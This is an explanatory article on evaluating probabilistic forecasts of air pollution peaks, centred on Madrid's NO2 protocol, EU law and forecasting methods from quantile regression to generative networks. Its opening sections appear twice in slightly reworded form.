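# Probabilistic forecasts of air pollution peaks: how to evaluate them when restrictions are costly

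## Why authorities forecast pollution peaks, and what a wrong forecast costs

An air pollution peak is a short period in which a pollutant's concentration passes an official threshold. Many cities respond with emergency measures lasting a day or a few days, such as lower speed limits, driving bans for older cars or a halt to building work. People need notice of these measures, so authorities often have to base the decision on a forecast. An ordinary forecast gives one predicted concentration, while a probabilistic forecast gives the chance that the concentration will pass the threshold. The authority then has to decide how large a chance justifies a restriction. Counting how often a probabilistic forecast was right is not enough to judge it, partly because peaks are rare and partly because missed peaks and false alarms harm different people.

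### Why the air turns bad

Nitrogen dioxide (NO2), one of the three pollutants that matter most here, is a gas that in cities comes largely from vehicle exhaust. Traffic is much the same from one working week to the next, so the weather usually causes the peaks. The Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Protocolo de actuación para episodios de contaminación por dióxido de nitrógeno*, the city council's December 2018 plan for NO2 episodes, briefly describes the mechanism. Under high pressure, with clear skies and no wind, the ground loses heat at night and chills the air just above it, while warmer air stays on top. This is called an inversion, and sinking air can create another one higher up. The exhaust then cannot disperse sideways or upwards, so NO2 builds up with each further still day.

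Besides the weather, NO2 levels depend on the daily rhythm of traffic. Hourly data from 2013 to 2017 at Escuelas Aguirre, one of Madrid's more polluted stations, show one peak in the morning and another in the evening, with the highest average at about 19:00 (Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte, 2020, *Probabilistic forecasting approaches for extreme NO2 episodes*). The values also vary most at those hours, so the hours that matter are the hardest to forecast.

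Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across; PM10 also includes coarser particles, up to 10 micrometres. Some particles come directly from exhausts, brakes, tyres and building sites, some form in the air from other pollutants, and some blow in from far away. In 2025, PM10 exceeded its daily limit at Madrid's Farolillo station only on days with dust from Africa, according to the Ayuntamiento de Madrid's annual air quality report, *Calidad del aire 2025*.

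Ozone forms in the air when other pollutants react in sunlight, so it peaks in the warm months. On eleven days in 2025, all between 29 May and 7 August, Madrid exceeded the ozone level at which it must inform the public.

Which pollutant dominates depends on the city. Fuller, Baker and Walton (2020) explain in *Forecasting Accuracy for Emergency Measures*, a study for the Greater London Authority, that ozone and particles cause most of London's widespread episodes, while NO2 is too localised to cause many. This matters for restrictions because a driving ban acts directly on NO2 but has no effect on Saharan dust.

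### How a threshold becomes a restriction

Madrid's protocol is a good example because researchers have built forecasts around it. It sets three levels for NO2, measured in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). The city reaches the pre-warning level when two stations in the same zone pass 180 µg/m³ at the same time for two hours running, or when any three stations in the network do so for three hours. The warning level works the same way at 200 µg/m³. The city reaches the alert level when three stations in one zone (or two in the north-west, which has few stations) pass 400 µg/m³ for three hours.

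What follows depends on the level and on how many days the episode lasts.

| Scenario | What brings it about | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One day above pre-warning | 70 km/h limit on the M-30 ring road and its approach roads |
| 2 | Two days running above pre-warning, or one above warning | Vehicles with no environmental label may not drive on or inside the M-30; only zero-emission and "ECO" vehicles may use regulated parking |
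| 3 | Three days running above pre-warning, or two above warning | The ban on unlabelled vehicles covers the whole municipality |
| 4 | Four days running above warning | Vehicles with a "B" label may not drive on or inside the M-30 either |
| Alert | One day above alert | Only zero-emission and "ECO" vehicles may drive anywhere in the municipality |

The driving bans run from 06:30 to 22:00, with a list of exemptions. In August 2026, *¿Puedo usar el coche si hay alerta por ozono en Madrid?* (Cuéllar del Rey, 2026) still described a municipal protocol that limits traffic according to the severity of the episode. Delhi's Graded Response Action Plan works similarly, with officials adding restrictions on building work, diesel generators, trucks and older cars as the city's air quality index worsens.

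Under the Madrid protocol, a level counts as passed if the stations record it or the city's model predicts it, and an episode begins only if the weather forecast is also unfavourable. Restrictions that wait for station readings can come too late. On a Monday in January 2021, two stations in the south of the city passed 180 µg/m³ at 20:00 and 21:00, Gacetín Madrid (2021) reported. A driving ban starting at 06:30 the next morning would not have helped the people who breathed that air on Monday evening, and it would have helped no one if the wind had picked up overnight. The air stayed still, so the city kept its lower speed limits through Tuesday. It lifted them at midnight because rain and strong wind were forecast.

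A 2012 review of short-term plans across the EU, cited by Fuller et al., found that an authority relying on measurements alone may not act until the episode has passed. Most cities therefore combined measurements with forecasts, and relied heavily on forecasts when deciding whether to continue or stop their measures. There was no broad agreement on how to combine the two.

### What European law requires

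The law governing these plans changes in December 2026, when the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2881* (2024) replaces Directive 2008/50/EC. Member states have until 11 December 2026 to write most of the new directive into national law, and the old one lapses the next day. Spain's government drafted a decree to replace its 2011 air quality decree and took comments on the draft from 10 December 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to the Diputació de Barcelona's *Informació pública sobre projecte de reial decret* (2025).

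Article 20 of the new directive, like Article 24 of the old one, obliges a member state to draw up a short-term action plan wherever pollution risks passing an alert threshold. A state may do without a plan for ozone if it could not significantly reduce the risk, length or severity of the episode. For particles, the plan may be limited to protecting people and telling them how to avoid exposure if local geography, weather or home heating leaves little room to cut the peak. Otherwise, states must consider measures including traffic restrictions, cheap or free public transport, a stop to construction, street cleaning and flexible work.

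The alert threshold for NO2 has fallen from 400 to 200 µg/m³ over three consecutive hours. Particles now have alert thresholds too, set as daily averages of 50 µg/m³ for PM2.5 and 90 µg/m³ for PM10. The ozone threshold is 240 µg/m³, and a short-term plan applies when stations measure that level, or a forecaster predicts it, for three consecutive hours.

The EU's alert threshold is therefore now the same as that of Madrid's middle level, while the city's strictest scenario still requires 400 µg/m³, a value that Madrid had never reached when it adopted the protocol. In 2025, no station in the city recorded an hour at even the lower threshold of 200 µg/m³.

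Article 15 requires states to carry out the emergency measures in their plans without undue delay when pollution passes an alert threshold and, "where appropriate", when a model or other forecasting tool predicts that it will. States must also warn the public, if possible within a few hours, and give a forecast of the area affected and of whether pollution will get better or worse.

The article gives no figure for how sure the forecaster must be. Madrid's protocol comes closer, since its definition of an episode includes a "high probability" of exceeding one of the levels, but it doesn't define "high" numerically. Whoever runs the system therefore has to choose the probability.

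Authorities also face some legal risk. According to *Cleaner air for Europe*, EUR-Lex's summary of the directive, citizens and non-governmental organisations can challenge short-term action plans in court, and people can claim compensation for damage to their health if authorities intentionally or negligently broke certain obligations. Those obligations include drawing up a short-term plan but not the requirements of Article 15, so a city that has a proper plan and misses a peak in good faith seems much safer legally than a city with no plan.

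### What a probability adds

A *point forecast* is a single predicted value with no statement of uncertainty, such as 170 µg/m³ at 19:00 tomorrow. A *predictive distribution* assigns probabilities across all possible concentrations. The forecaster can use it to calculate the *exceedance probability*, the chance that the concentration will pass the threshold.

A point forecast doesn't show how likely pollution is to pass the threshold. Suppose the forecast for two different evenings is 170 µg/m³, the threshold is 180, and forecast errors follow a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. On one evening the weather is settled and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 µg/m³, so the chance of passing 180 is about 2%. On the other evening a weak front may arrive and the standard deviation is 20, so the chance is about 31%. An official who sees only the point forecasts has no reason to treat the evenings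 differently, and would probably do nothing on either.

Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte make roughly this case for probabilistic forecasts in Madrid. Traffic restrictions disrupt people's routines and are unpopular, so a local government needs to know how certain the forecast is before it imposes them. Forecasts will remain uncertain for some time. Fuller and his colleagues point out that episodes occur in a narrow range of weather conditions that are hard to predict, and that models have to use annual emissions figures, which miss the differences between seasons, weekdays and hours.

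The *base rate* is the share of all hours or days on which a peak occurs. In the London study, pollution reached "moderate" or worse on around 10% of days. Madrid's eleven ozone days in 2025 come to 3% of the year. For NO2, the base rate has fallen so far that Madrid has gone long periods without activating its protocol. As of late 2023, the city had last activated it in December 2021, according to MiraCorredor's *La capital cerró octubre con los mejores datos de calidad del aire*. NO2 was still falling in 2026, as Europa Press' *Madrid cumplirá por quinto año la normativa europea de calidad del aire* (2026) reported. The decline is good for Madrid, but it makes forecasts harder to test there, because a forecaster can only show skill at predicting peaks when peaks occur.

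A low base rate also makes bad forecasts look accurate. A forecast of clean air in London every day would be right about 90% of the time, but it would be useless because it would never warn of a peak.

### Four outcomes, and who pays for them

Once an authority has turned a forecast into a yes or a no, the day can end in one of four ways.

| | A peak occurs | No peak occurs |
|---|---|---|
| **The authority forecasts a peak** | Hit | False alarm |
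| **The authority forecasts no peak** | Miss | Correct quiet day |

A false alarm affects drivers first. In Madrid's second scenario, the owner of an unlabelled car can't drive to work inside the M-30, even if the air turns out to be fine. Firms with old vans lose deliveries, and public transport operators have to provide extra capacity. The authority also loses trust, and people who left the car at home for nothing may be slower to do it next time.

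When a forecast misses a pollution peak, it harms the people who breathe the air, especially children and those who are already ill. Almost none of them can trace an asthma attack to a forecast that was too low, while a driver who is fined knows which restriction led to the fine. I therefore expect public complaints to be biased towards false alarms, whichever kind of error does more harm.

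## Why authorities forecast pollution peaks, and what a wrong forecast costs

An air pollution peak is a short period in which the concentration of a pollutant exceeds an authority's threshold. Many cities respond to peaks with emergency measures lasting a day or a few days, such as lower speed limits, driving bans for older cars or a halt to building work. People need notice of these measures, so authorities often have to rely on forecasts to decide on them before they know how bad the air will get. An ordinary forecast gives one predicted concentration, while a probabilistic forecast gives the chance that the concentration will exceed the threshold. The authority then has to decide how large a chance justifies a restriction. Counting how often a probabilistic forecast was right is not enough to judge it, partly because peaks are rare and partly because missed peaks and false alarms hurt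 different people.

### Why the air turns bad

Nitrogen dioxide (NO2), one of the three pollutants that matter most here, is a gas that in cities comes largely from vehicle exhaust. Traffic changes little from one working week to the next, so the weather usually causes the peaks. The Madrid city council's December 2018 plan for NO2 episodes, *Protocolo de actuación para episodios de contaminación por dióxido de nitrógeno*, briefly explains how. Under high pressure, with clear skies and no wind, the ground loses heat at night and chills the air just above it, while warmer air stays on top. Meteorologists call this an inversion. Sinking air can create another inversion higher up. Exhaust then disperses little, either sideways or upwards, and the pollution gets worse with each further still day.

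NO2 levels depend on daily traffic patterns as well as the weather. At Escuelas Aguirre, one of Madrid's more polluted stations, hourly data from 2013 to 2017 show NO2 peaking in the morning and again in the evening, with the highest average at about 19:00 (Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte, 2020, *Probabilistic forecasting approaches for extreme NO2 episodes*). The values also vary more at those hours, which makes forecasting harder when pollution is highest.

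Fine particles, or PM2.5, are less than 2.5 micrometres across; PM10 also includes coarser particles, up to 10 micrometres. Some particles come straight from exhausts, brakes, tyres and building sites, some form in the air from other pollutants, and some blow in from far away. At Madrid's Farolillo station, PM10 exceeded its daily limit in 2025 only on days with dust from Africa, according to the Ayuntamiento de Madrid's annual air quality report, *Calidad del aire 2025*.

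Ozone forms in the air when other pollutants react in sunlight, so it tends to peak in the warm months. On eleven days in 2025, all between 29 May and 7 August, ozone in Madrid passed the level at which the city must inform the public.

The dominant pollutant varies by city. In London, ozone and particles cause most widespread episodes, while NO2 is too localised to cause many (Fuller, Baker and Walton, 2020, *Forecasting Accuracy for Emergency Measures*, a study for the Greater London Authority). This matters for restrictions because a driving ban acts directly on NO2 but cannot reduce particle pollution from Saharan dust.

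### How a threshold becomes a restriction

Madrid's protocol is a useful example because researchers have built forecasts around it. It has three levels, triggered by NO2 concentrations in micrograms per cubic metre of air (µg/m³). The city reaches the pre-warning level when two stations in the same zone pass 180 µg/m³ together for two consecutive hours, or when any three stations in the network do so for three hours. The warning level works the same way at 200 µg/m³. The city reaches the alert level when three stations in one zone (or two in the north-west, which has only two) pass 400 µg/m³ for three hours.

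What follows depends on the level and on how many days the episode lasts.

| Scenario | What brings it about | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One day above pre-warning | 70 km/h limit on the M-30 ring road and its approach roads |
| 2 | Two days running above pre-warning, or one above warning | Vehicles with no environmental label may not drive on or inside the M-30; only zero-emission and "ECO" vehicles may use regulated parking |
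| 3 | Three days running above pre-warning, or two above warning | The ban on unlabelled vehicles covers the whole municipality |
| 4 | Four days running above warning | Vehicles with a "B" label may not drive on or inside the M-30 either |
| Alert | One day above alert | Only zero-emission and "ECO" vehicles may drive anywhere in the municipality |

The driving bans run from 06:30 to 22:00, with exemptions. In August 2026, *¿Puedo usar el coche si hay alerta por ozono en Madrid?* (Cuéllar del Rey, 2026) still described a municipal protocol that limits traffic according to the severity of the episode. Under Delhi's Graded Response Action Plan, officials similarly add restrictions on building work, diesel generators, trucks and older cars as the air quality index worsens.

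Madrid can act when its stations record one of these levels or its model predicts one, provided that the weather forecast is unfavourable. Restrictions that wait for a measurement can come too late. In January 2021, the Villaverde and Plaza Elíptica stations recorded more than 180 µg/m³ at 20:00 and 21:00 on a Monday (Gacetín Madrid, 2021). A driving ban that starts at 06:30 the next morning doesn't protect the people who breathed that air on Monday evening, and it helps no one if the wind picks up overnight. In this case the air stayed still, so the city kept its lower speed limits through Tuesday. It lifted them at midnight because rain and strong wind were forecast.

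Fuller and colleagues draw on a 2012 review of short-term plans across the EU and warn that an authority relying on measurements alone may not act until the episode has passed. Most cities in the review therefore combined measurements with forecasts, though they had no common method for doing so. They relied heavily on forecasts when deciding whether to continue or stop acting.

### What European law requires

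The European Union is replacing the law behind these plans, Directive 2008/50/EC, with *Directive (EU) 2024/2881* (2024). Member states have until 11 December 2026 to write most of the new directive into national law, and the old one lapses the next day. Spain drafted a decree to replace its 2011 air quality decree and took comments on the draft from 10 December 2025 to 22 January 2026, according to the Diputació de Barcelona's *Informació pública sobre projecte de reial decret* (2025).

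Article 20 of the new directive, like Article 24 of the old one, requires member states to draw up a short-term action plan wherever pollution risks passing an alert threshold. A state may do without a plan for ozone if it could not significantly reduce the risk, length or severity of the episode. For particles, the plan may be limited to protecting people and telling them how to avoid exposure if local geography, weather or home heating leaves very little room to cut the peak. Otherwise, states must consider measures such as traffic restrictions, cheap or free public transport, a stop to construction, street cleaning and flexible work.

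The alert threshold for NO2 has fallen from 400 µg/m³ over three consecutive hours to 200. Particles now have alert thresholds too, with daily averages of 50 µg/m³ for PM2.5 and 90 for PM10. The ozone threshold is 240 µg/m³, and a short-term plan applies when stations measure that level, or a forecaster predicts it, for three consecutive hours.

The EU's alert threshold now equals that of Madrid's middle level, 200 µg/m³, while the city's harshest scenario still requires 400 µg/m³, a concentration Madrid had never exceeded when it adopted the protocol. No station in the city reached even 200 µg/m³ in any hour of 2025.

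Article 15 requires states to carry out the emergency measures in their plans without undue delay when pollution passes an alert threshold and, "where appropriate", when a model or other forecasting tool predicts that it will. They must also warn the public, within a few hours if possible. A warning about a coming peak should include the area at risk and whether pollution will get better or worse.

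The article gives no figure for how sure the forecaster must be. The definition of an episode in Madrid's protocol includes a "high probability" of passing one of the levels, but the protocol attaches no number to "high". Whoever runs the system therefore has to choose the probability.

Authorities also face some legal risk. According to *Cleaner air for Europe*, EUR-Lex's official summary of the directive, citizens and non-governmental organisations can challenge short-term action plans, and people can claim compensation for damage to their health if authorities intentionally or negligently broke certain obligations. These include the obligation to draw up a short-term plan but not those in Article 15, so a city that has a proper plan and misses a peak in good faith seems much safer legally than a city with no plan.

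### What a probability adds

A *point forecast* is a single predicted value with no statement of uncertainty, such as 170 µg/m³ at 19:00 tomorrow. A *predictive distribution* assigns probabilities to all possible concentrations. The forecaster can use it to calculate the *exceedance probability*, the chance that the concentration will pass the threshold.

A point forecast doesn't show how likely pollution is to pass the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 180 µg/m³ and the forecast for two different evenings is 170. On one evening the weather is settled, and the forecaster expects errors of about 5 µg/m³ either way (a standard deviation of 5, on a bell-shaped distribution), so the chance of passing 180 is about 2%. On the other evening a weak front may arrive, and the standard deviation is 20, which raises the chance to about 31%. An official who sees only the point forecasts has no reason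 to treat the evenings differently, and would probably do nothing on either.

Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte make roughly this case for probabilistic forecasts in Madrid. Traffic restrictions disrupt people's routines and are unpopular, so a local government needs to know how certain the forecast is before it imposes them. Forecasts are uncertain partly because episodes occur in a narrow range of weather conditions that are hard to predict, as Fuller and colleagues point out, and partly because the models have to work from annual emissions figures, which miss the differences between seasons, weekdays and hours.

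The *base rate* is the share of all hours or days on which a peak occurs. In London, pollution reaches "moderate" or worse on around 10% of days. Madrid's eleven ozone days in 2025 come to 3% of the year. NO2 peaks have become so rare there that the protocol can go unused for years. As of late 2023, the city had last activated it in December 2021, according to MiraCorredor's *La capital cerró octubre con los mejores datos de calidad del aire*. NO2 was still falling in 2026, according to Europa Press' *Madrid cumplirá por quinto año la normativa europea de calidad del aire* (2026). This makes forecasts hard to test in Madrid, because a forecaster can only show skill at predicting peaks if some occur.

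A low base rate also makes bad forecasts look accurate. A forecast of clean air in London every day would be correct on about 90% of days but would miss every pollution peak.

### Four outcomes, and who pays for them

Once an authority has turned a forecast into a yes or a no, the day can end in one of four ways.

| | A peak occurs | No peak occurs |
|---|---|---|
| The authority forecasts a peak | Hit | False alarm |
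| The authority forecasts no peak | Miss | Correct quiet day |

A false alarm affects drivers first. In Madrid's second scenario, the owner of an unlabelled car can't drive to work inside the M-30, even if the air turns out to be fine. Firms with old vans lose deliveries, and the public transport system has to find extra capacity. The authority also loses trust, and people who left the car at home for nothing may be less willing to do it next time.

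A missed peak harms the people who breathe the air, above all children and those who are already ill. Almost no one can trace an asthma attack to a forecast that was too low, whereas a driver who is fined knows which restriction led to the fine. This probably skews public complaints towards false alarms, whichever error does more harm. Both errors may well hurt poorer residents more, because air pollution tends to affect their health more (a point acknowledged in the preamble to the new directive) and they are more likely to own the old cars that a ban takes off the road.

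A restriction costs as much when the forecast is a hit as when it is a false alarm, and it helps only if less traffic means cleaner air. It can also distort the forecast's record, because if it keeps NO2 under the threshold, the stations measure no peak and the day is counted as a false alarm.

The correct quiet day costs nothing, and it is by far the most common.

The relative harm of false alarms and missed peaks depends on what the authority does with a warning. The London service that Fuller and colleagues studied only informs people, through emails to schools and displays at bus stops and in the Underground. A false alarm there does little harm, so the service normally uses the most pessimistic of three forecasts. False alarms would do much more harm if each warning took cars off the road, and Fuller and colleagues suggest that London might then need a less cautious service, or a trigger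 that combines the severity of the episode with a probability.

During a pollution episode in February 2019, Madrid promised to announce before noon which measures would apply that Wednesday (Gacetín Madrid, 2019). The data for the forecast first become available at 10:00, which leaves an official about two hours to decide. If the forecast gives a 30% chance of passing 180 µg/m³ the next evening, the official must judge in that time whether to trust that probability and whether it is high enough to justify keeping thousands of people from driving to work.

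## Defining the peak and computing its probability

A "30% chance of a peak" can mean, for example, a 30% chance that one station passes 180 µg/m³ in a particular hour, or that two stations in the same zone both stay above that level for the same two hours. The probabilities of these two events can differ widely on the same evening. Madrid's protocol depends on groups of stations, so the official can't judge from one station's probability, however accurate, whether the city will reach a level that triggers restrictions.

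### The event has to match the rule

An evaluator should write down the definition of the event before looking at any forecasts, including the pollutant, the level, the zone, the stations that count, how many of them must exceed the level and for how many consecutive hours. Madrid's pre-warning level is reached when two stations in one zone exceed 180 µg/m³ for two consecutive hours, or when any three in the network do so for three. The Ayuntamiento de Madrid has 24 stations: ten inside the M-30, six in the north-east, three in the south-east, three in the south-west and two in the north-west. Since any two stations in a zone are enough, 45 pairs can trigger the protocol inside the M-30 but only one pair can in the north-west.

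The neighbouring town of Coslada uses the same threshold as Madrid, 180 µg/m³ for two hours, but its single station is enough to reach the level, according to the town's leaflet *El protocolo para los episodios de alta contaminación de NO2* (2021). Success in forecasting Coslada's peaks is therefore little evidence of skill in forecasting Madrid's.

Small details can also change the event. Madrid's Urbanización Embajada station has been out of service since 1 September 2025 because of work on a metro line, according to the Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Carta de Servicios de Calidad del Aire 2026* (2026). That leaves five working stations in the north-east and cuts the number of possible pairs there from 15 to 10. The protocol also lists the Plaza Elíptica station under another name, Fernández Ladreda, which could easily cause errors when matching data files. If stations A and B pass 180 at 20:00,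 and B and C pass it at 21:00, it is not entirely clear whether the event has occurred. The protocol's wording seems to require the same two stations in both hours, but the evaluator has to choose one interpretation and apply it consistently.

The outcomes should come from measurements alone, even though the protocol also accepts the city's own predictions. The Ayuntamiento de Madrid's *Estructura para el conjunto de datos* (2024) describes the city's published file of measures applied since 10 December 2018. Using that file as a list of peaks would be a mistake, because the city may have acted on a forecast, and the evaluator would then be scoring the forecast partly against itself.

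The forecast also has to arrive in time. An October 2018 version of the protocol, which the Ayuntamiento de Madrid replaced that December, required the city to announce driving and parking bans before noon on the previous day. With data available at 10:00 and a ban running from 06:30 to 22:00 the next day, the forecast must cover roughly 20 to 36 hours ahead. Accuracy one hour ahead therefore doesn't show that a forecast is useful for this decision.

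### From a distribution to a probability

Once the event is defined, the forecaster computes its probability from a predictive distribution. The simplest case is one station in one hour. NO2 concentrations can't fall below zero and occasionally climb very high, so their distribution is lopsided. It is roughly lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the concentrations roughly follow a normal distribution.

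Suppose two forecasts have the same median, 130 µg/m³, but the standard deviation of the logarithm is 0.35 in one and 0.15 in the other. The logarithm of the threshold, 180 µg/m³, is 0.325 above the logarithm of the median. Dividing 0.325 by each standard deviation puts the threshold 0.93 standard deviations above the median in the wide forecast and 2.17 in the narrow one. A table of the normal distribution then gives the probability of exceeding the threshold in each case.

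| | Wide forecast (0.35) | Narrow forecast (0.15) |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 130 µg/m³ | 130 µg/m³ |
| Value with a 10% chance of being passed | 204 µg/m³ | 158 µg/m³ |
| Chance of passing 180 µg/m³ | about 18% | about 1.5% |
| Chance of passing 200 µg/m³ | about 11% | about 0.2% |

An authority that acts at 10% would restrict traffic on one of these days but not the other. The ratio between the two forecast probabilities grows with the threshold, from about 12 to 1 at 180 µg/m³ to more than 50 to 1 at 200, so an error in the width of the distribution most distorts the probabilities of the worst peaks.

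Forecasters have three main ways to get such a distribution. They can estimate its percentiles from past data, run a physical model many times, or train a neural network to generate many possible outcomes.

### Quantile regression

A quantile is the value below which a given share of outcomes fall; the 0.9 quantile is the 90th percentile. Ordinary regression predicts an average, while quantile regression predicts a chosen quantile. The difference lies in the penalty for errors during training, known as the *pinball loss*. For a quantile τ, a prediction q and a measured value y, the loss is:

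- τ × (y − q) if the measurement is at or above the prediction
- (1 − τ) × (q − y) if the measurement is below it

Suppose a model is learning the 90th percentile and predicts 180 µg/m³. If the station measures 200, the loss is 0.9 × 20 = 18. If it measures 160, the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2. The loss for predicting too low is nine times the loss for predicting too high by the same amount, so training pushes the prediction upwards until only about one measurement in ten lies above it. With τ = 0.5, errors of equal size in either direction give the same loss, and the model learns the median.

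Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte (2021), in *Comparing quantile regression methods for probabilistic forecasting of NO2 pollution levels*, used this approach when comparing ten models at Madrid's Escuelas Aguirre station. Their forecasts start at 10:00 and cover each of the next 60 hours. The models use 102 inputs, including recent NO2 and ozone levels, the calendar and a European pollution forecast. For several of the methods, they trained a separate model for each of five percentiles, then fitted a normal distribution to the five predictions on the logarithmic scale.

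The fitting step turns a few percentiles into a full distribution. For example, if the models predict a median of 130 and a 90th percentile of 204, the logarithms of those values differ by 0.45. In a normal distribution, the 90th percentile lies 1.28 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.45 / 1.28, or about 0.35, as in the wide forecast above. With all five percentiles, the fit finds the curve that is closest to them overall.

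Pérez Vasseur and Aznarte point out that fitting a curve also helps with the upper tail, where there is too little data to estimate extreme percentiles directly. But the shape of the curve then determines the tail. If real NO2 peaks are more frequent than a lognormal curve implies, the peak probabilities the authority needs will be too low, even if the five percentiles are right.

SOCAIRE, a forecasting system built for the city of Madrid, avoids that assumption by predicting all 99 whole percentiles for each station and hour. De Medrano, de Buen Remiro and Aznarte explain in *SOCAIRE* (2020) that a lognormal curve doesn't always fit. But percentiles estimated separately can come out in the wrong order, mostly at the extremes, with the 98th above the 99th, for example, so they smooth the percentiles with a curve that can only rise. The forecast still contains no direct estimate beyond the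 99th percentile, so any probability below 1% depends on how the curve continues.

### Ensembles of physical models

A physical model simulates the weather, emissions and chemistry that determine pollutant concentrations. Each run gives a single forecast, so forecasters run the model several times with different plausible inputs to get a distribution. The resulting set of forecasts is called an *ensemble*. If 7 of the 28 forecasts in an ensemble exceed the threshold, the simplest estimate of the exceedance probability is 25%.

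*Probabilistic aspects of meteorological and ozone regional ensemble forecasts* uses ensembles of exactly that size to study five August days in 2004 in the Lower Fraser Valley in Canada. The researchers combined four weather forecasts with seven emission scenarios. One scenario left emissions unchanged, and the others raised or lowered nitrogen oxides, volatile organic compounds (carbon-based gases that help to form ozone) or both by 50%. Varying the emissions mattered more than varying the weather for the probability of high ozone. It was necessary to cover how high ozone rose, while varying the weather helped to capture when and where it rose.

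Five days at five stations is not much evidence, but the result is plausible because an ensemble that varies only the weather treats emissions as known, which they never are. The members of an ensemble also aren't necessarily equally likely. Nobody had shown that a 50% cut in emissions was as probable as no change, so counting members gives a raw probability that still needs checking against observations. The study's ensembles remained biased even after the researchers corrected for the average error.

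The other problem is computing time. A single five-day global forecast from the Copernicus Atmosphere Monitoring Service (CAMS), the EU's air pollution forecasting service, takes roughly 1,000 seconds on 8,000 processors (Harder, Flemming and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS-COMPO*). That is about 2,200 processor-hours, so a 28-member ensemble would take about 62,000. Weather services run ensembles routinely, but Harder and colleagues say they still require too much computation for atmospheric composition.

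### Generative networks

Neural networks need much less computing power to run. AIFS-COMPO, which Harder and colleagues developed at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, produces a global five-day forecast in 50 seconds on one graphics processor, with values every three hours for NO2, ozone, particles and other pollutants. But AIFS-COMPO and Aurora, a large neural network for weather and air pollution, each produce a single forecast, and running either again with the same inputs gives the same result.

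Their training also tends to flatten peaks. AIFS-COMPO was trained to minimise the mean squared error, and the forecast that minimises expected squared error is the average of all possible outcomes. Suppose smoke will pass over either the northern or the southern suburbs of a city, with equal probability, and PM2.5 will be 80 µg/m³ under the smoke and 10 elsewhere. A forecaster who picks one side is right half the time and wrong by 70 the other half, so the expected squared error is 2,450. A forecaster who predicts 45 everywhere is always wrong by 35, which reduces it to 1,225. Predicting 45 therefore scores better, but it puts both suburbs below the EU's new alert threshold of 50, which one of them is certain to exceed.

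A generative network produces a set of possible outcomes instead of their average. In this example, about half the maps should show smoke over the north and half over the south, so each suburb gets a probability of 50%. *Synergistic Neural Forecasting of Air Pollution with Stochastic Sampling* (2025) adds a generative step to an ordinary network's forecast for this reason, and reports less underestimation of extremes.

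*Global probabilistic forecasting of air pollution at the kilometre scale* (Kheder, Boy and Liu, October 2026) presents Foehn, a generative network that forecasts daily average PM2.5 one to seven days ahead on a 1 km grid covering all inhabited land. In tests on 2022 data, Foehn was more accurate than the CAMS forecast at three-quarters of stations.

Foehn first works out where the air will come from. For each land cell half a degree wide, a program releases 32 virtual particles on the target day and traces them back through the forecast wind to the start day, allowing for turbulence, rain and particles settling out. It also adds up the emissions the air collects on the way. A small network then selects which information about the start day to carry along those paths. The main network uses this, together with the weather forecast and the start day's pollution map, to make its forecast.

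The main network uses *flow matching* to turn random noise into a pollution map. Kheder and colleagues train it by mixing a real map with a map of random noise in varying proportions. The network learns to predict, from the mixture, the difference between the real map and the noise, which is the direction the mixture has to move toward the real map. To make a forecast, the program starts from fresh noise and follows the predicted direction in four steps. Each noise map produces a different pollution map, which becomes one member of the ensemble.

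This network is also trained with a squared error, but generating the map in steps prevents most of the same blurring. At the start, the map is pure noise, and the network can only predict the average of all possible days. Going all the way there in a single step would produce a blurred map. The first step covers just 3% of the way, which leaves the map slightly closer to some outcomes than to others. The network bases its next prediction on this updated map, and the later steps bring the map to one of those outcomes.

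This training alone produced members that were too similar, with a spread about half their error. Kheder and colleagues corrected most of this with a short second round of training on the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rewards a distribution for being accurate and suitably wide. Harder and colleagues suggest CRPS training for a future version of AIFS-COMPO.

| System | Where it forecasts | Time step and range | What it produces |
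|---|---|---|---|
| SOCAIRE | 24 stations in Madrid | Hourly, 2 days | Full distribution |
| CAMS global forecast | Grid of about 40 km | 3-hourly, 5 days | Single forecast |
| Aurora | Grid of about 40 km | 12-hourly, 5 days | Single forecast |
| AIFS-COMPO | Grid of about 80 km | 3-hourly, 5 days | Single forecast |
| Foehn | Grid of 1 km, PM2.5 only | Daily, 7 days | Ensemble |

None of the newer systems can replace SOCAIRE for Madrid's NO2 protocol. All 24 stations lie within about 17 by 19 km, so a single cell of the coarser grids could contain them all. The forecast would then give no separate values for checking the protocol's "two stations in the same zone" condition. Foehn has enough spatial detail but forecasts daily particle levels, not hourly NO2, so it better suits the EU's PM2.5 threshold, which is a daily average.

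Foehn isn't ready for that use either. It starts from 1 km maps that only become available long afterwards, so all its 1 km forecasts so far are reconstructions of past days. All its ensemble members also use the same weather forecast. The network can learn how wrong such forecasts usually are, but its inputs don't directly show whether tomorrow's is unusually uncertain.

The number of ensemble members also limits which probabilities a forecast can give. Kheder and colleagues used four members for most of their tests, so the share passing a threshold can only be 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. If the true chance of a peak is 20%, all four members will stay below the threshold about 41% of the time. With 16 members, which they used for individual episodes, that falls to about 3%. An authority that wants to act when the probability reaches 10% needs many more than four members.

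### Why hours and stations need a joint forecast

The protocol's event involves several stations and hours at once, so separate probabilities for each station are not enough to compute its probability. Suppose two stations each have a 20% chance of passing 180 µg/m³ at 20:00. The chance that at least one does is between 20% and 40%, depending on how likely both are to do so.

| How the two stations behave | Both pass | At least one passes |
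|---|---|---|
| They never pass together | 0% | 40% |
| They are independent | 4% | 36% |
| Their forecast errors have a correlation of 0.8 | about 13% | about 27% |
| They always pass together | 20% | 20% |

Pollution levels at real stations are not independent, because the same still air covers the whole city. A forecaster who ignores this will overstate the chance that at least one station passes the threshold and understate the chance that both do.

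The error is much larger when a peak must last for consecutive hours. If two stations each have a 20% chance of passing the threshold in each of two hours, and the forecaster treats all four events as independent, the chance that both stations pass it in both hours is 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. If the four events always occur together, the chance is 20%, 125 times as high.

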